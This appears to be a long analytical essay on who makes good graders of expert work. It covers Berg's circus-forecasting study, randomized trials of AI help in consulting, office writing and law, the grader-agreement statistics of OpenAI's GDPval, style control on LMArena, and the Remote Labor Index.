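Exam markers learn a standard that someone else has set, but a circus manager choosing acts for next year's show has to predict how an audience will respond to an act it has never seen. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) tested whether managers predict this better than the performers who invent the acts.

*Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* (Association for Psychological Science, 2016) describes a study of 339 circus professionals from 43 countries and 150 laypeople. Of the professionals, 177 were creators, 120 were managers and 42 were both. Each participant watched ten videos, drawn at random from 100, and forecast the percentages of the public who would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. A separate audience of 13,248 people then each watched and rated one video. They could also share it and give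 the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators made the most accurate forecasts, but only when the act was someone else's. Managers did no better than laypeople overall, and people with both roles fell in between. Grant reports in *Run It By Your Peers* that creators were about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often people would share other creators' videos. Managers were also 56% more likely than creators to underrate a strong, novel act by at least five places out of ten.

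Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. Managers judged those acts more accurately than their creators did, as Berg explained in an interview with Abrahams (2021). Creators also lost their advantage in judging other people's acts if their own ideas had been poor but had succeeded with the audience anyway, possibly because they learned the wrong lesson from that success.

Most of the managers had once been creators, according to Lee (2016), so they did not lack domain expertise. Berg's explanation is that the two jobs exercise different kinds of thinking. People who invent acts first use divergent thinking to search for new combinations that might work, then convergent thinking to test the results against what they know. Managers see the finished idea and go straight to convergent thinking, which favours acts that resemble past successes.

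People who become managers might differ from those who keep performing, so Berg also ran an experiment that assigned roles at random. Some participants generated ideas for new products, and others described criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. The idea generators were significantly more likely to put the best one first.

The best idea was also highly novel, so the result has two possible explanations. Inventing things may help people recognise a good new idea, or it may simply make them fonder of novelty. That fondness would have made their judgments less accurate if consumers had disliked the novel idea. The circus study is some evidence for the first explanation, because several novel acts flopped there and creators were still more accurate than managers.

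### Settled criteria and new work

Teaching experience did little to improve exam marking, but inventing circus acts helped people forecast which acts would succeed. This may be because the markers had a mark scheme, a trainer and feedback, while the circus managers had none of these. Training can apparently replace much of the experience of doing the work if the field agrees on what counts as good. When the work is new, there may be no standard to teach, and people who still do that kind of work may see possibilities that others miss. Trained graders could probably check whether the forecast in a market report states its assumptions and follows from the figures, but an analyst who still builds forecasts might be better at recognising that an unusual method is an improvement.

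But experienced evaluators sometimes judge new ideas well. Åstebro and Koehler studied forecasts by experts at a programme that advised inventors. The experts rated each idea on 37 attributes and combined the ratings by intuition. Across 559 ideas, their forecasts accurately ranked the chances of reaching the market, though some discouraging forecasts may have come true because they led inventors to give up. Rating ideas on a fixed list of attributes may keep evaluators from relying too much on what succeeded before. The managers in Berg's study were not given such a list or shown how audiences had received earlier acts, so training might have closed the gap.

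Neither main study had a group with only evaluation experience. Royal-Dawson and Baird's experienced markers had all taught, and most of Berg's managers had performed. People who have only evaluated are hard to find in many fields. Journal editors, for example, have usually done research themselves.

The work was also unlike most professional work. An adult with an English degree can be expected to write better than most 14-year-olds, but someone grading a legal memo may be assessing an argument they could not have produced. Berg's participants were predicting how popular circus acts would be, but a trapeze act can delight an audience and still be unsafe, and skill at predicting popularity would not help anyone notice a badly fixed rope.

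## Trials of AI help in consulting, office writing and law

A trial of AI help randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and then compares the results. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference in grades comes either from better work or from the way graders respond to AI-assisted work. Random assignment can't separate these two, so the way work is presented can inflate the measured gain however many people take part. The three trials below used models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have long surpassed, so their grading methods are now more interesting than the size of the gains.

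### Consulting: one set of answers, several panels

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, released in 2023 and later published in the journal *Organization Science*, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used OpenAI's GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the participants, 385 people, spent 90 minutes developing a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, with tasks ranging from listing ten ideas to writing a press release. The researchers hired ten MBA students to grade the answers from 1 to 10, with three graders for each answer. The graders used a simple rubric that covered creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. The researchers told them to judge quality rather than length, and they did not know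 who had used AI.

The researchers later had the answers regraded by students of product and industrial design who had experience in footwear design. The paper calls them experts, and they presumably knew more about shoes than the MBA students did, but they were not senior designers. GPT-4 also graded the answers.

| Graders and material | Average without AI | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and introduction |
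|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, all 18 questions | 4.38 | 1.31 (30%) | 1.48 (34%) |
| Design students, all 18 questions | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
| Design students, creativity of single ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 (12%) | 0.57 (14%) |
| GPT-4, all 18 questions | 7.10 | 1.22 (17%) | 1.35 (19%) |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison of graders. The gain was larger when design students graded the work than when MBA students did, so the MBA students' lack of footwear experience probably did not inflate the gain they found.

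In the third row, the design students saw individual ideas in random order and rated only their creativity, ignoring spelling and grammar. The gain was about a third of its size in the second row. This probably has more to do with what they were grading than with specialists looking past AI's polished writing, since three of the same specialists found the largest gain of all when they graded complete answers. The 18 questions also asked for plans, memos and marketing copy.

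When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gains from AI help were about the same in points as when the MBA students did, but much smaller in percentages, because GPT-4's average grade for the unaided answers was much higher. A claim such as "quality rose by 30%" therefore depends on how generous the graders are.

The paper goes too far in calling the agreement between different kinds of graders strong evidence against systematic bias and against the idea that AI-generated content fools graders. Both panels were students reading text, and both could have liked the same confident tone and tidy structure. The researchers adjusted for spelling and grammar mistakes, which left the gain almost unchanged, but that adjustment would not remove any effect of tone or structure. Nobody made the shoes or tried to sell them, whereas Ju and Aral's advertising experiment also measured customers' responses.

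How well the MBA students agreed depends on the statistic. Their average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means roughly that a third of the variation in single grades came from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 across questions. On another measure, Gwet's AC2, agreement was 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. AC2 as used here gives partial credit for near misses. On a ten-point scale, two grades that are *d* points apart count as

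1 − (*d* / 9)²

of a full match. A two-point gap earns 0.95, although two points is more than the whole effect of AI.

The graders' averages ranged from 4.0 to 7.1, and such differences in strictness lower the first statistic. They should not favour either group of consultants, because the grading was blind and the assignment random. But strictness does not explain all the disagreement. Kendall's tau, which depends only on how graders rank the answers, averaged 0.38. Ignoring ties, two graders put a pair of answers in the same order about 69% of the time. The average gain is still clear because hundreds of consultants each answered many questions. A manager who used one such grade to judge one consultant would have much weaker evidence.

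### A persuasive note with the wrong answer

The other 373 consultants had a task with a right answer. They wrote a note to the head of a fictional clothing company, recommending one of its three brands for investment. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the conclusion. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance.

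BCG consultants marked the recommendations as right or wrong. Of the people working without AI, 84.5% were right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. For the two GPT-4 groups combined, the drop was 19 percentage points. The wording in the paper's abstract, "19% less likely", would ordinarily mean a drop of about 16 points. GPT-4's marking matched the human marking in more than 97% of cases. Domain expertise is needed to prepare the case, but once somebody has worked out the right answer, it hardly matters who checks the recommendations against it.

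Two other panels, one of BCG consultants who had not taken part and one of business students with grading experience, scored the same notes from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Both panels used a rubric, and neither knew the right recommendation. Unaided notes averaged 5.9, notes written with GPT-4 averaged 6.9, and notes written with both GPT-4 and the introduction averaged 7.3.

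AI raised these scores even when the recommendation was wrong. Unaided consultants averaged 5.3 when they were wrong and 6.0 when they were right. AI added an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points to wrong notes, so a wrong note written with AI would probably score about 7, a point more than a correct note written without it. This estimate is rough because only about 20 unaided consultants chose the wrong brand.

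The researchers had asked the graders about the argument, not the choice of brand, so the graders had not necessarily been fooled. But most professional work has no answer key, so coherence may be most of what a reader can judge. A note that overlooks a crucial interview can still be consistent with everything it mentions. To find the omission, a grader would have to read the interviews, open the spreadsheet and redo part of the analysis. Experience helps a grader suspect an omission, but it is a poor substitute for reading the source documents.

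Polish can also hide differences between writers. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes experiments in which employers and investors read pitches by job candidates and entrepreneurs whose expertise the researchers knew. On average, access to AI made the pitches less informative about that expertise. But in some cases, particularly among writers from countries where English is not the main language, AI helped experts more than non-experts, which made the experts easier to identify. So presentation can also distort grades without AI, when readers undervalue a good idea in awkward English.

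### Office writing: graders from the same occupations

Graders in the next trial worked in the same occupations as the people whose work they graded. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals online in early 2023. They were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each completed two short tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, an analysis plan or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task.

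Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Noy and Zhang asked them to treat each text as if they had come across it at work. On the second task, the average grade was 4.53 in the group with access to ChatGPT and 3.80 in the other group. The group with access also finished about 11 minutes faster than the other group, which took 27 minutes on average.

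The average correlation between two graders of the same text was 0.44. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of *k* graders is when the correlation between any two is *r*:

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For three graders this gives 1.32 / 1.88, or 0.70, and for ten, 0.89. But shared preferences also raise *r*, so the formula shows only how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the grades. The graders also had a financial reason to agree, because they earned $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus as much as $8 depending on how closely their grades matched other people's.

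Besides an overall grade, the graders gave separate grades for writing quality, content and originality, and ChatGPT raised all of them by similar amounts. It may have improved all three qualities equally, or there may have been a halo effect, in which a good first impression raises the grade for everything else. If a fluent opening makes a grader more generous about originality, the separate grades add less information than they seem to.

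Most participants edited ChatGPT's text lightly or not at all. Their texts received no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output, and people who spent longer editing did no better. Much of the editing was superficial, but these graders would also have missed some useful edits. If a marketer corrected the name of a product feature, a marketer at another company would have no way to notice.

The tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang explain that checking all the claims in open-ended research would have overwhelmed the budget for graders. The cost of grading therefore helped determine what kind of work the trial could study. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge their writing needed, for example about their customers or products.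 Only someone who knows the company can judge whether a press release should go out, though a grader from the same occupation can judge whether it is competent.

The measured gain could depend on who graded the work. A grant committee, for example, might prefer the less elegant of two applications if it described the applicant's project more precisely. The trial used only one kind of grader, so it can't show how much the gain depends on that choice.

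### Law: academics as graders

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal tasks, including analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. The students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources before it answers) or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, which legal academics graded blind. Using o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also led to some invented material, while students with Vincent AI had about as many inventions as students without AI. A grader who judged only how well the analysis read would have missed this difference.

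Academics have several advantages as graders of such work. Law teachers regularly mark dozens of answers to the same question, often anonymously, which gives them experience most practitioners lack. They know how to check whether a case exists and supports the point a student cites it for. They also have no stake in whether a law firm's staff or software looks good.

Law professors may know less about how clients and courts use a document. A client who asks whether to sign a lease may want a recommendation, an estimate of the risk and one clause to renegotiate. A professor could give a higher mark to a careful survey of both sides that the client would never finish reading. Courts have their own filing rules and length limits, and a litigator may know that an argument will irritate the judge even if it is respectable in theory. Many law professors have practised, so this is a risk to check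 rather than assume.

A grader who is independent of the employer can still have a stake in the study. Academics who grade the results of their own experiment may hope for a clear finding, which could bias their grades. Blind grading reduces this risk, and a second grader from outside the team would reduce it further.

In GDPval, the benchmark of occupational tasks, practising lawyers graded the legal work by comparing a document by an AI with one by an experienced lawyer, without knowing which was which. This tested whether AI's work was as good as a practitioner's, whereas the academics graded how much AI improved students' work. A memo could be a large improvement for a student and still be unfit to send to a client. The two evaluations also used different tasks and scales, so comparing their results reveals little about the graders. Researchers could have practising lawyers grade the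 students' memos too, to see whether the ranking of the tools changed.

### Senior practitioners and outsiders

One argument for having senior practitioners grade is that they know the consequences of the work. A partner in a consulting firm has seen clients ignore sound advice because it was impractical, and has had to explain mistakes that a junior colleague thought minor. Partners also set the standard in practice. At BCG, promotion depends largely on strict performance appraisals. The researchers surveyed 11 of the firm's managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the experiment's tasks drew on skills that matter for hiring and promotion. However, MBA students graded the answers about the shoe.

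Cost is a plausible reason. The consultants produced about 6,100 answers about the shoe, so grading each one three times would take more than 18,000 grades. If each grade took two minutes, the work would take about 600 hours and cost about $300,000 at an illustrative partner rate of $500 an hour. Noy and Zhang needed roughly 2,700 grades for their two tasks. At their rates, full sessions would have cost between about $3,100 and $4,700.

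Suitable senior people are also scarce, and a busy partner who skims a hundred answers may grade worse than a student who reads them. As a compromise, senior practitioners could grade a random sample. Two partners grading the same 300 answers, at two minutes per answer, would need 20 hours in total. The researchers could then check whether the partners and the cheaper graders found similar gains from AI, and replace or retrain the cheaper graders if not.

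House style is harder to deal with. Firms teach their staff how to order an argument, how much to hedge and what a good slide looks like. A partner may see departures from these habits as errors. That could lower the grades of work done with AI, or raise them if the model has learned to write like a consultant. Partners from the same firm would share this bias, so adding more of them as graders would not remove it.

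In the experiment with the clothing brands, BCG consultants and business students scored the same notes for coherence, but the main analysis uses the average of their scores. Separate results would show whether people inside the firm found a larger or smaller gain from AI than outsiders did.

Graders from outside the employer are less likely to share its habits, and they have no reason to protect its reputation. A firm that sells advice about AI might want a trial to show large benefits, while its staff might want it to show that AI can't replace them. Blinding makes it harder for either preference to affect the grades, but an employer can also influence a trial through the tasks and rubrics. BCG helped to design the tasks and collected the data, which the academics then analysed. Even so, performance with AI was substantially worse on one of the two tasks.

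Outside graders are independent, but they lack context and may not know, for example, that the client rejected the same proposal last year. An outside specialist found the invented references in Deloitte's report, but the department's own staff might have been better placed to judge whether a recommendation was practical. A panel of both insiders and outsiders would make up for more of these weaknesses than a larger panel of either group alone, provided the researchers report the two groups' grades separately before averaging them.

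### Measuring and reporting the outcome

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI help, in fields including biosecurity, education and labour. One, who worked on cybersecurity, asked who would care about a gain on unrealistic tasks. Others warned that a trial usually has to restrict how participants can approach a problem, so finding no benefit from AI with one approach does not rule out a benefit with another.

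The interviewees suggested measuring several dimensions of performance and scoring parts of a task separately. In BCG's clothing task, for example, a single combined grade could have hidden that notes became more coherent but less often correct. The interviewees also suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before the trial whether the planned measure is a good stand-in for the real outcome, and recording what they would conclude from different results. It is easier to agree that a measure is adequate at that stage, because nobody knows yet whom it favours.

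Participants generally know whether they are using AI, and their expectations can affect their work. Interviewees in a study by Paskov and colleagues mentioned hiding the conditions from graders and analysts as a partial remedy. One who had studied AI in law recruited students as participants because practising lawyers' time was too expensive, a constraint that also applies to graders. None of the nine challenges the study drew from the interviews is specifically about choosing graders, and its section on recruitment is about the people who do the tasks.

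Readers often learn too little about graders to judge the grading for themselves. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues examined how language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 report human evaluations of long texts. They read 284 papers in full, used AI to help analyse more than 1,800 others, and found widespread under-reporting.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, has three criteria for human graders. Each is worth one point, with half a point for meeting a minimum. The criteria are easy to extend to work trials, and the table applies them to the main article by Noy and Zhang.

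| Criterion | Minimum | For full credit, also | Noy and Zhang's article | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders, how researchers recruited them, any training | Experienced professionals from the same occupations; no total number or recruitment method | 0.5 |
| How they graded | Instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how researchers settled disagreements | Blind, 1 to 7, "as if encountered in a work setting"; three per text, averaged | 1 |
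| How well they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic | Average correlation of 0.44 | 1 |

The article scores 2.5 out of 3, and a sentence or two about recruitment would probably have brought it to 3. The score measures what the article discloses, not how good the grading was, so reporting a correlation of 0.1 would have received the same full point.

The three criteria also do not explicitly cover whether graders earned more for agreeing with one another, although Noy and Zhang disclose this in a note. They do not cover which source documents the graders had while grading, either. For the clothing company's brands, a reader would need to know whether the graders had read the interviews to interpret a high score for coherence.

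## GDPval: graders from the same occupation

Noy and Zhang's graders worked in the same occupations as the writers they graded, but the texts were short and needed little specialist knowledge. OpenAI also used graders from the same occupation, on a much larger scale, for *GDPval*, which compares work done by AI models alone with work done by professionals. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average.

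OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, concierges and private detectives. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and human graders judged AI models on 220 of them, five per occupation.

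In one task on the developers' *GDPval* conference slides, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write instructions for colleagues on booking the club's accommodation for new and prospective members. Two reference files supply the steps and the screenshots. The result should be a PDF that is easy to follow, "professionally branded" and suitable for print.

### Recruiting the graders

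OpenAI advertised on LinkedIn and similar sites, approached some people directly, and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed fluent English and at least four years of full-time work in the occupation, and they went through an AI-assisted interview. Prospective graders also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. Most of the people accepted were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The task writers averaged 14 years' experience, but OpenAI did not report a separate average for the graders or how many graders there were. The graders clearly had domain expertise, but how much evaluation experience they had is unknown.

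Graders earned at least $40 an hour, and their pay did not depend on whose work they preferred. OpenAI occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks. Staff monitored how long people took, and reviewers flagged careless submissions. These checks can catch lazy graders, but not diligent graders with unusual standards. None of the paper's authors graded.

### How a comparison works

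The grader reads the request and the reference files, opens the unlabelled pieces of work and ranks them by how well they fulfil the request. The grader judges each piece as a whole but also has to write down detailed reasons. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task, about 27% of the time a professional needed to do it. That is long enough to check a spreadsheet's formulas against the source files, which the graders who scored the consultants' notes for coherence did not have to do.

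AI models give different answers to the same request, so the researchers collected three from each model for each task. Three graders compared each answer with the human professional's work. That made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Even at one hour per comparison and the minimum rate of $40 an hour, grading one model would cost about $79,000.

All nine comparisons use the same human document, so they are not independent tests. A model's result for lawyers, for example, comes from 45 comparisons but only five documents by human lawyers. If one of those five documents is poor, the model gets nine easy wins. The results for single occupations are therefore much less certain than the overall result.

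### What 71% agreement means

The appendix of *GDPval* defines agreement in an unusual way. Each grader's verdict becomes a number *H*, which is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same answer,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

The 71% agreement (70.8% before rounding) includes half credit for pairs of graders in which one called a tie and the other had a preference. If one grader prefers the AI's work, another calls a tie and the third prefers the human's, the two pairs that include the tie score 0.5 each and the other pair scores 0. Average agreement is then 0.33, although no two graders gave the same verdict.

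The 71% figure is also not corrected for chance. If graders chose at random, preferring the AI 40% of the time and the human 50%, with 10% ties, their agreement on this measure would be 51%. Against that baseline, 71% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. Chance agreement is higher for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree in about 78% of cases, ignoring ties. This is probably one reason the researchers found the highest agreement for the least capable models. They could have used kappa despite the ties, because a weighted version for ordered verdicts has existed since the 1960s.

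A second round of grading makes the noise easier to understand. The researchers asked other experts in the same occupation to rate cases that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic (roughly 3% catastrophic). Most often, the experts found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. The researchers did not report such ratings for GPT-5's wins, which could also contain dangerous mistakes.

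### From 48% to 74%, and perhaps beyond

The first results, from autumn 2025, are now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%.

When the researchers presented the paper at a conference in 2026, the *GDPval* slides showed that several newer models had passed 50% and the best had reached about 74% wins or ties against human professionals. This is the most recent score that OpenAI has clearly attributed to human graders. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) lists scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its results table does not identify the graders.

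OpenAI also has an automated grader, based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and AI graders often favour their own output. If the automated grader produced the newer scores, the rise from 74% to 84.9% could be partly due to the change of grader.

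The 50% line is also easy to misread. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, distinguishes the share of wins from the share of wins plus ties. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 35% is level with the human professionals, but its wins and ties add up to 65%. Claude Opus 4.1's early score of 47.6% for wins plus ties means it lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. A score of 74% means the model lost 26% of the time, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly half of all comparisons were ties.

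Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes GDPval-AA, another ranking based on the same tasks, in which GPT-5.5 scored 1785. That is an Elo rating, like those of chess players, and can't be converted into a percentage of wins against human professionals. OpenAI's launch page for its next generation, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table of professional benchmarks but no score for this one.

### What the graders complained about

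The first version of *GDPval* drew a neat contrast. Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy, losing mainly because of formatting errors. The published version gives GPT-5 credit for following instructions instead of for accuracy, and includes a breakdown of the reasons graders gave. Adding up its subcategories gives these totals:

| Fault, as a share of all samples | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
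|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Not following instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting errors | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

By this count, GPT-5 had more trouble with instructions than with formatting, and slightly more trouble with instructions than Claude had. There is still some support for the original contrast, though it is weaker. Formatting made up about a third of GPT-5's recorded faults, a larger share than for any of the other three models, and GPT-5 had the fewest factual errors by a small margin. Claude also did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Plain text has little layout, so this fits the idea that Claude's advantage was visual, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations.

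These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the graders' written reasons into categories. They also don't explain most of the comparisons GPT-5 failed to win, since it failed to win about 61% and at most 18% of its samples had one of these faults. In the rest, graders may have wanted more detail or simply preferred the other document. The 2.2% figure for factual errors includes only those that graders noticed and thought worth mentioning, so the true rate may be much higher.

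### Five points from a better prompt

The researchers then tried to fix GPT-5's formatting with a long prompt. They told the model to avoid unusual characters and fonts, keep the text concise, and convert every page or slide into an image to check for cut-off or overlapping text. The share of GPT-5's PDFs with stray black squares fell from more than half to zero, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model inspected its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%.

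A set of instructions that any user could paste in raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points, nearly as much as making it reason for longer, which raised the rate by up to 6.1 points.

However, some of the 5 points may have come from better content, because the prompt also told the model to check its work against the request. The researchers made other improvements at the same time, including having GPT-5 produce four versions and pick the best. The experiment shows that simple changes, mostly to presentation, can raise the score, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from layout alone.

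Presentation can also reveal the author. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and they acknowledge that graders may have been able to tell which model wrote a piece. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A lawyer who recognises AI prose may mark it down out of dislike, or be impressed that a machine did so well. The researchers could have measured these effects by asking graders, after each comparison, to guess which document was the AI's, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those who guessed wrong.

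### Is good formatting part of the work?

There is a strong case for counting formatting. The golf club asked for a branded PDF that staff could follow, so the layout was part of the request. Black squares in a contract are a defect regardless of its content. Somebody has to fix them before the contract can go out, and a client who sees them may reasonably wonder what else nobody checked. OpenAI's researchers say their graders consider structure, style and aesthetics, and treat this as a strength of the benchmark.

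One argument against giving formatting much weight in grades is the halo effect. An analyst who opens a handsome market report may check its forecast less carefully. This shortcut makes some sense with human authors, because a person who aligned every table probably also checked the numbers, but an AI model can just as easily produce immaculate tables around a wrong number. Formatting is also easy to fix. If a prompt or an assistant can fix a slide in ten minutes, a large penalty for it makes the model look less useful than it is, while a wrong discount rate could go unnoticed and cost the client millions.

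Both sides can be right about different parts of the same verdict. A grader should give layout as much weight as the person using the document would. Giving it more weight than that is a bias, and so is letting it change what the grader believes about accuracy. A reader can't tell from a single win or loss whether the grader weighed layout properly or was biased by it.

In an experiment, researchers could make four versions of each document in a set: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The wrong versions would contain one planted error that matters, such as a misread figure that reverses a recommendation. The words and numbers would otherwise be the same in all four. Each grader would see only one version of each document and would give it an overall grade and a separate grade for accuracy, then list any errors they found.

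If polish raised the overall grade but not the accuracy grade, and graders found the planted error equally often in both versions, the graders would just be showing a preference for good layout. The researchers could then ask clients what they would pay for the polished version and check whether the graders valued it similarly. If polish raised the accuracy grade, or if graders found the error less often in the polished version, the graders would be biased. If they found the error in 70% of plain documents and 55% of polished ones, detecting that difference would take about 160 gradings of each version, by standard calculations. At 109 minutes per grading and $40 an hour, that comes to roughly $23,000, less than a third of the cost of grading one model.

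### Style control on LMArena

LMArena, a public ranking of AI models, tries to remove presentation effects with statistics. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, and in August 2024 three of its developers, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, added terms for style:

log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

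Each β is the logarithm of a model's strength. The four *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that difference. For length, the calculation starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 600-word answer with a 300-word one gives a difference of 300/900, or 0.33. The developers then rescaled each difference so that one unit was one standard deviation across all votes. The computer estimates the βs and γs together, but the ranking uses only the βs.

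Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If models A and B are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, with A's longer by one standard deviation, the odds in A's favour are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, so A wins about 56% of the time.

After the adjustment, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the version of GPT-4o that had been in first place. In 2025 LMArena made style control the default for its ranking and kept the unadjusted scores as an option.

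Unlike the experiment with four versions, this method can remove some real quality along with the padding, because a longer answer may win by explaining more. The method also works only if style varies within each model's answers. If one model always used headings and its rivals never did, no calculation could separate a preference for headings from a preference for that model's reasoning. OpenAI could add similar terms for page counts, charts and broken layouts, but the same problem would arise if AI documents differ consistently from human ones, as the em dashes suggest.

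### Are peers the right graders?

Graders from the same occupation know what a task is for and what usually goes wrong with it. A nurse can spot a drug interaction missing from a discharge note, and an accountant can spot a reconciliation that balances only because someone forced the figures to match. They also know which conventions matter, so they can tell an unusual but acceptable format from one that a regulator would reject. Few academics or MBA students could do this across GDPval's 44 occupations.

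The benchmark is also unusually well suited to grading by peers, because the files contain nearly everything they need. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and OpenAI left out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. In an office, a request is often two lines long, and the client hasn't written down the rest of what they want. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. A peer from another company would also find work harder to grade if the request left out that much.

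For some tasks, the peer is also the intended reader. The golf club's instructions are for other concierges, so a concierge is an ideal grader. A financial adviser's plan, however, is for a couple about to retire. Another adviser can check the assumptions about inflation but may not notice that the couple would stop reading on page two. The adviser may even prefer the human version because it follows the order that advisers learn in training.

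OpenAI paid the graders, chose the tasks and published the results, and it benefits if people believe that AI can do professional work. This concern is smaller because a competitor's model came first in the original results and the graders' pay did not depend on their verdicts. If the graders had an interest, it was the opposite one, because few people want to find that a machine does their job better. OpenAI could still have influenced the results through its choice of tasks. An outside body could check the results by recruiting its own graders for the same 220 tasks.

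Another check is whether people increase their use of AI more for the kinds of work on which it improves. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on the benchmark with business customers' use of the company's most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that departments where GPT-5.6 improved more tended to increase their use faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. Use also depends on price, habit and what managers allow, so even a strong correlation would support the peers' verdicts only indirectly.

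A document can be better than a colleague's and still not be good enough to pay for, so graders for the Remote Labor Index judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

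## Freelance projects and office tasks: the client's and the employer's standard

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

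OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index the same model's work was as good as the freelancer's in only 6.3% of projects. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work, since the freelance projects include a lot of video, audio and 3D modelling. The graders also answered different questions, but nobody has had the same work graded both ways, so we can't tell how much the question matters.

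### Judging for an imagined client

A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and the freelancer's work, and then examines the AI's work and gives it one of three grades, with a written reason:

1. The AI's work meets the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would turn it down.
2. It meets the brief equally well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
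3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three people grade each project and the majority decides. The automation rate, the benchmark's main score, is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. A grade of 1 can mean an empty file or a logo that needs one correction. A real client might ask for the correction, but the agents had no chance to revise their work after a client's comments.

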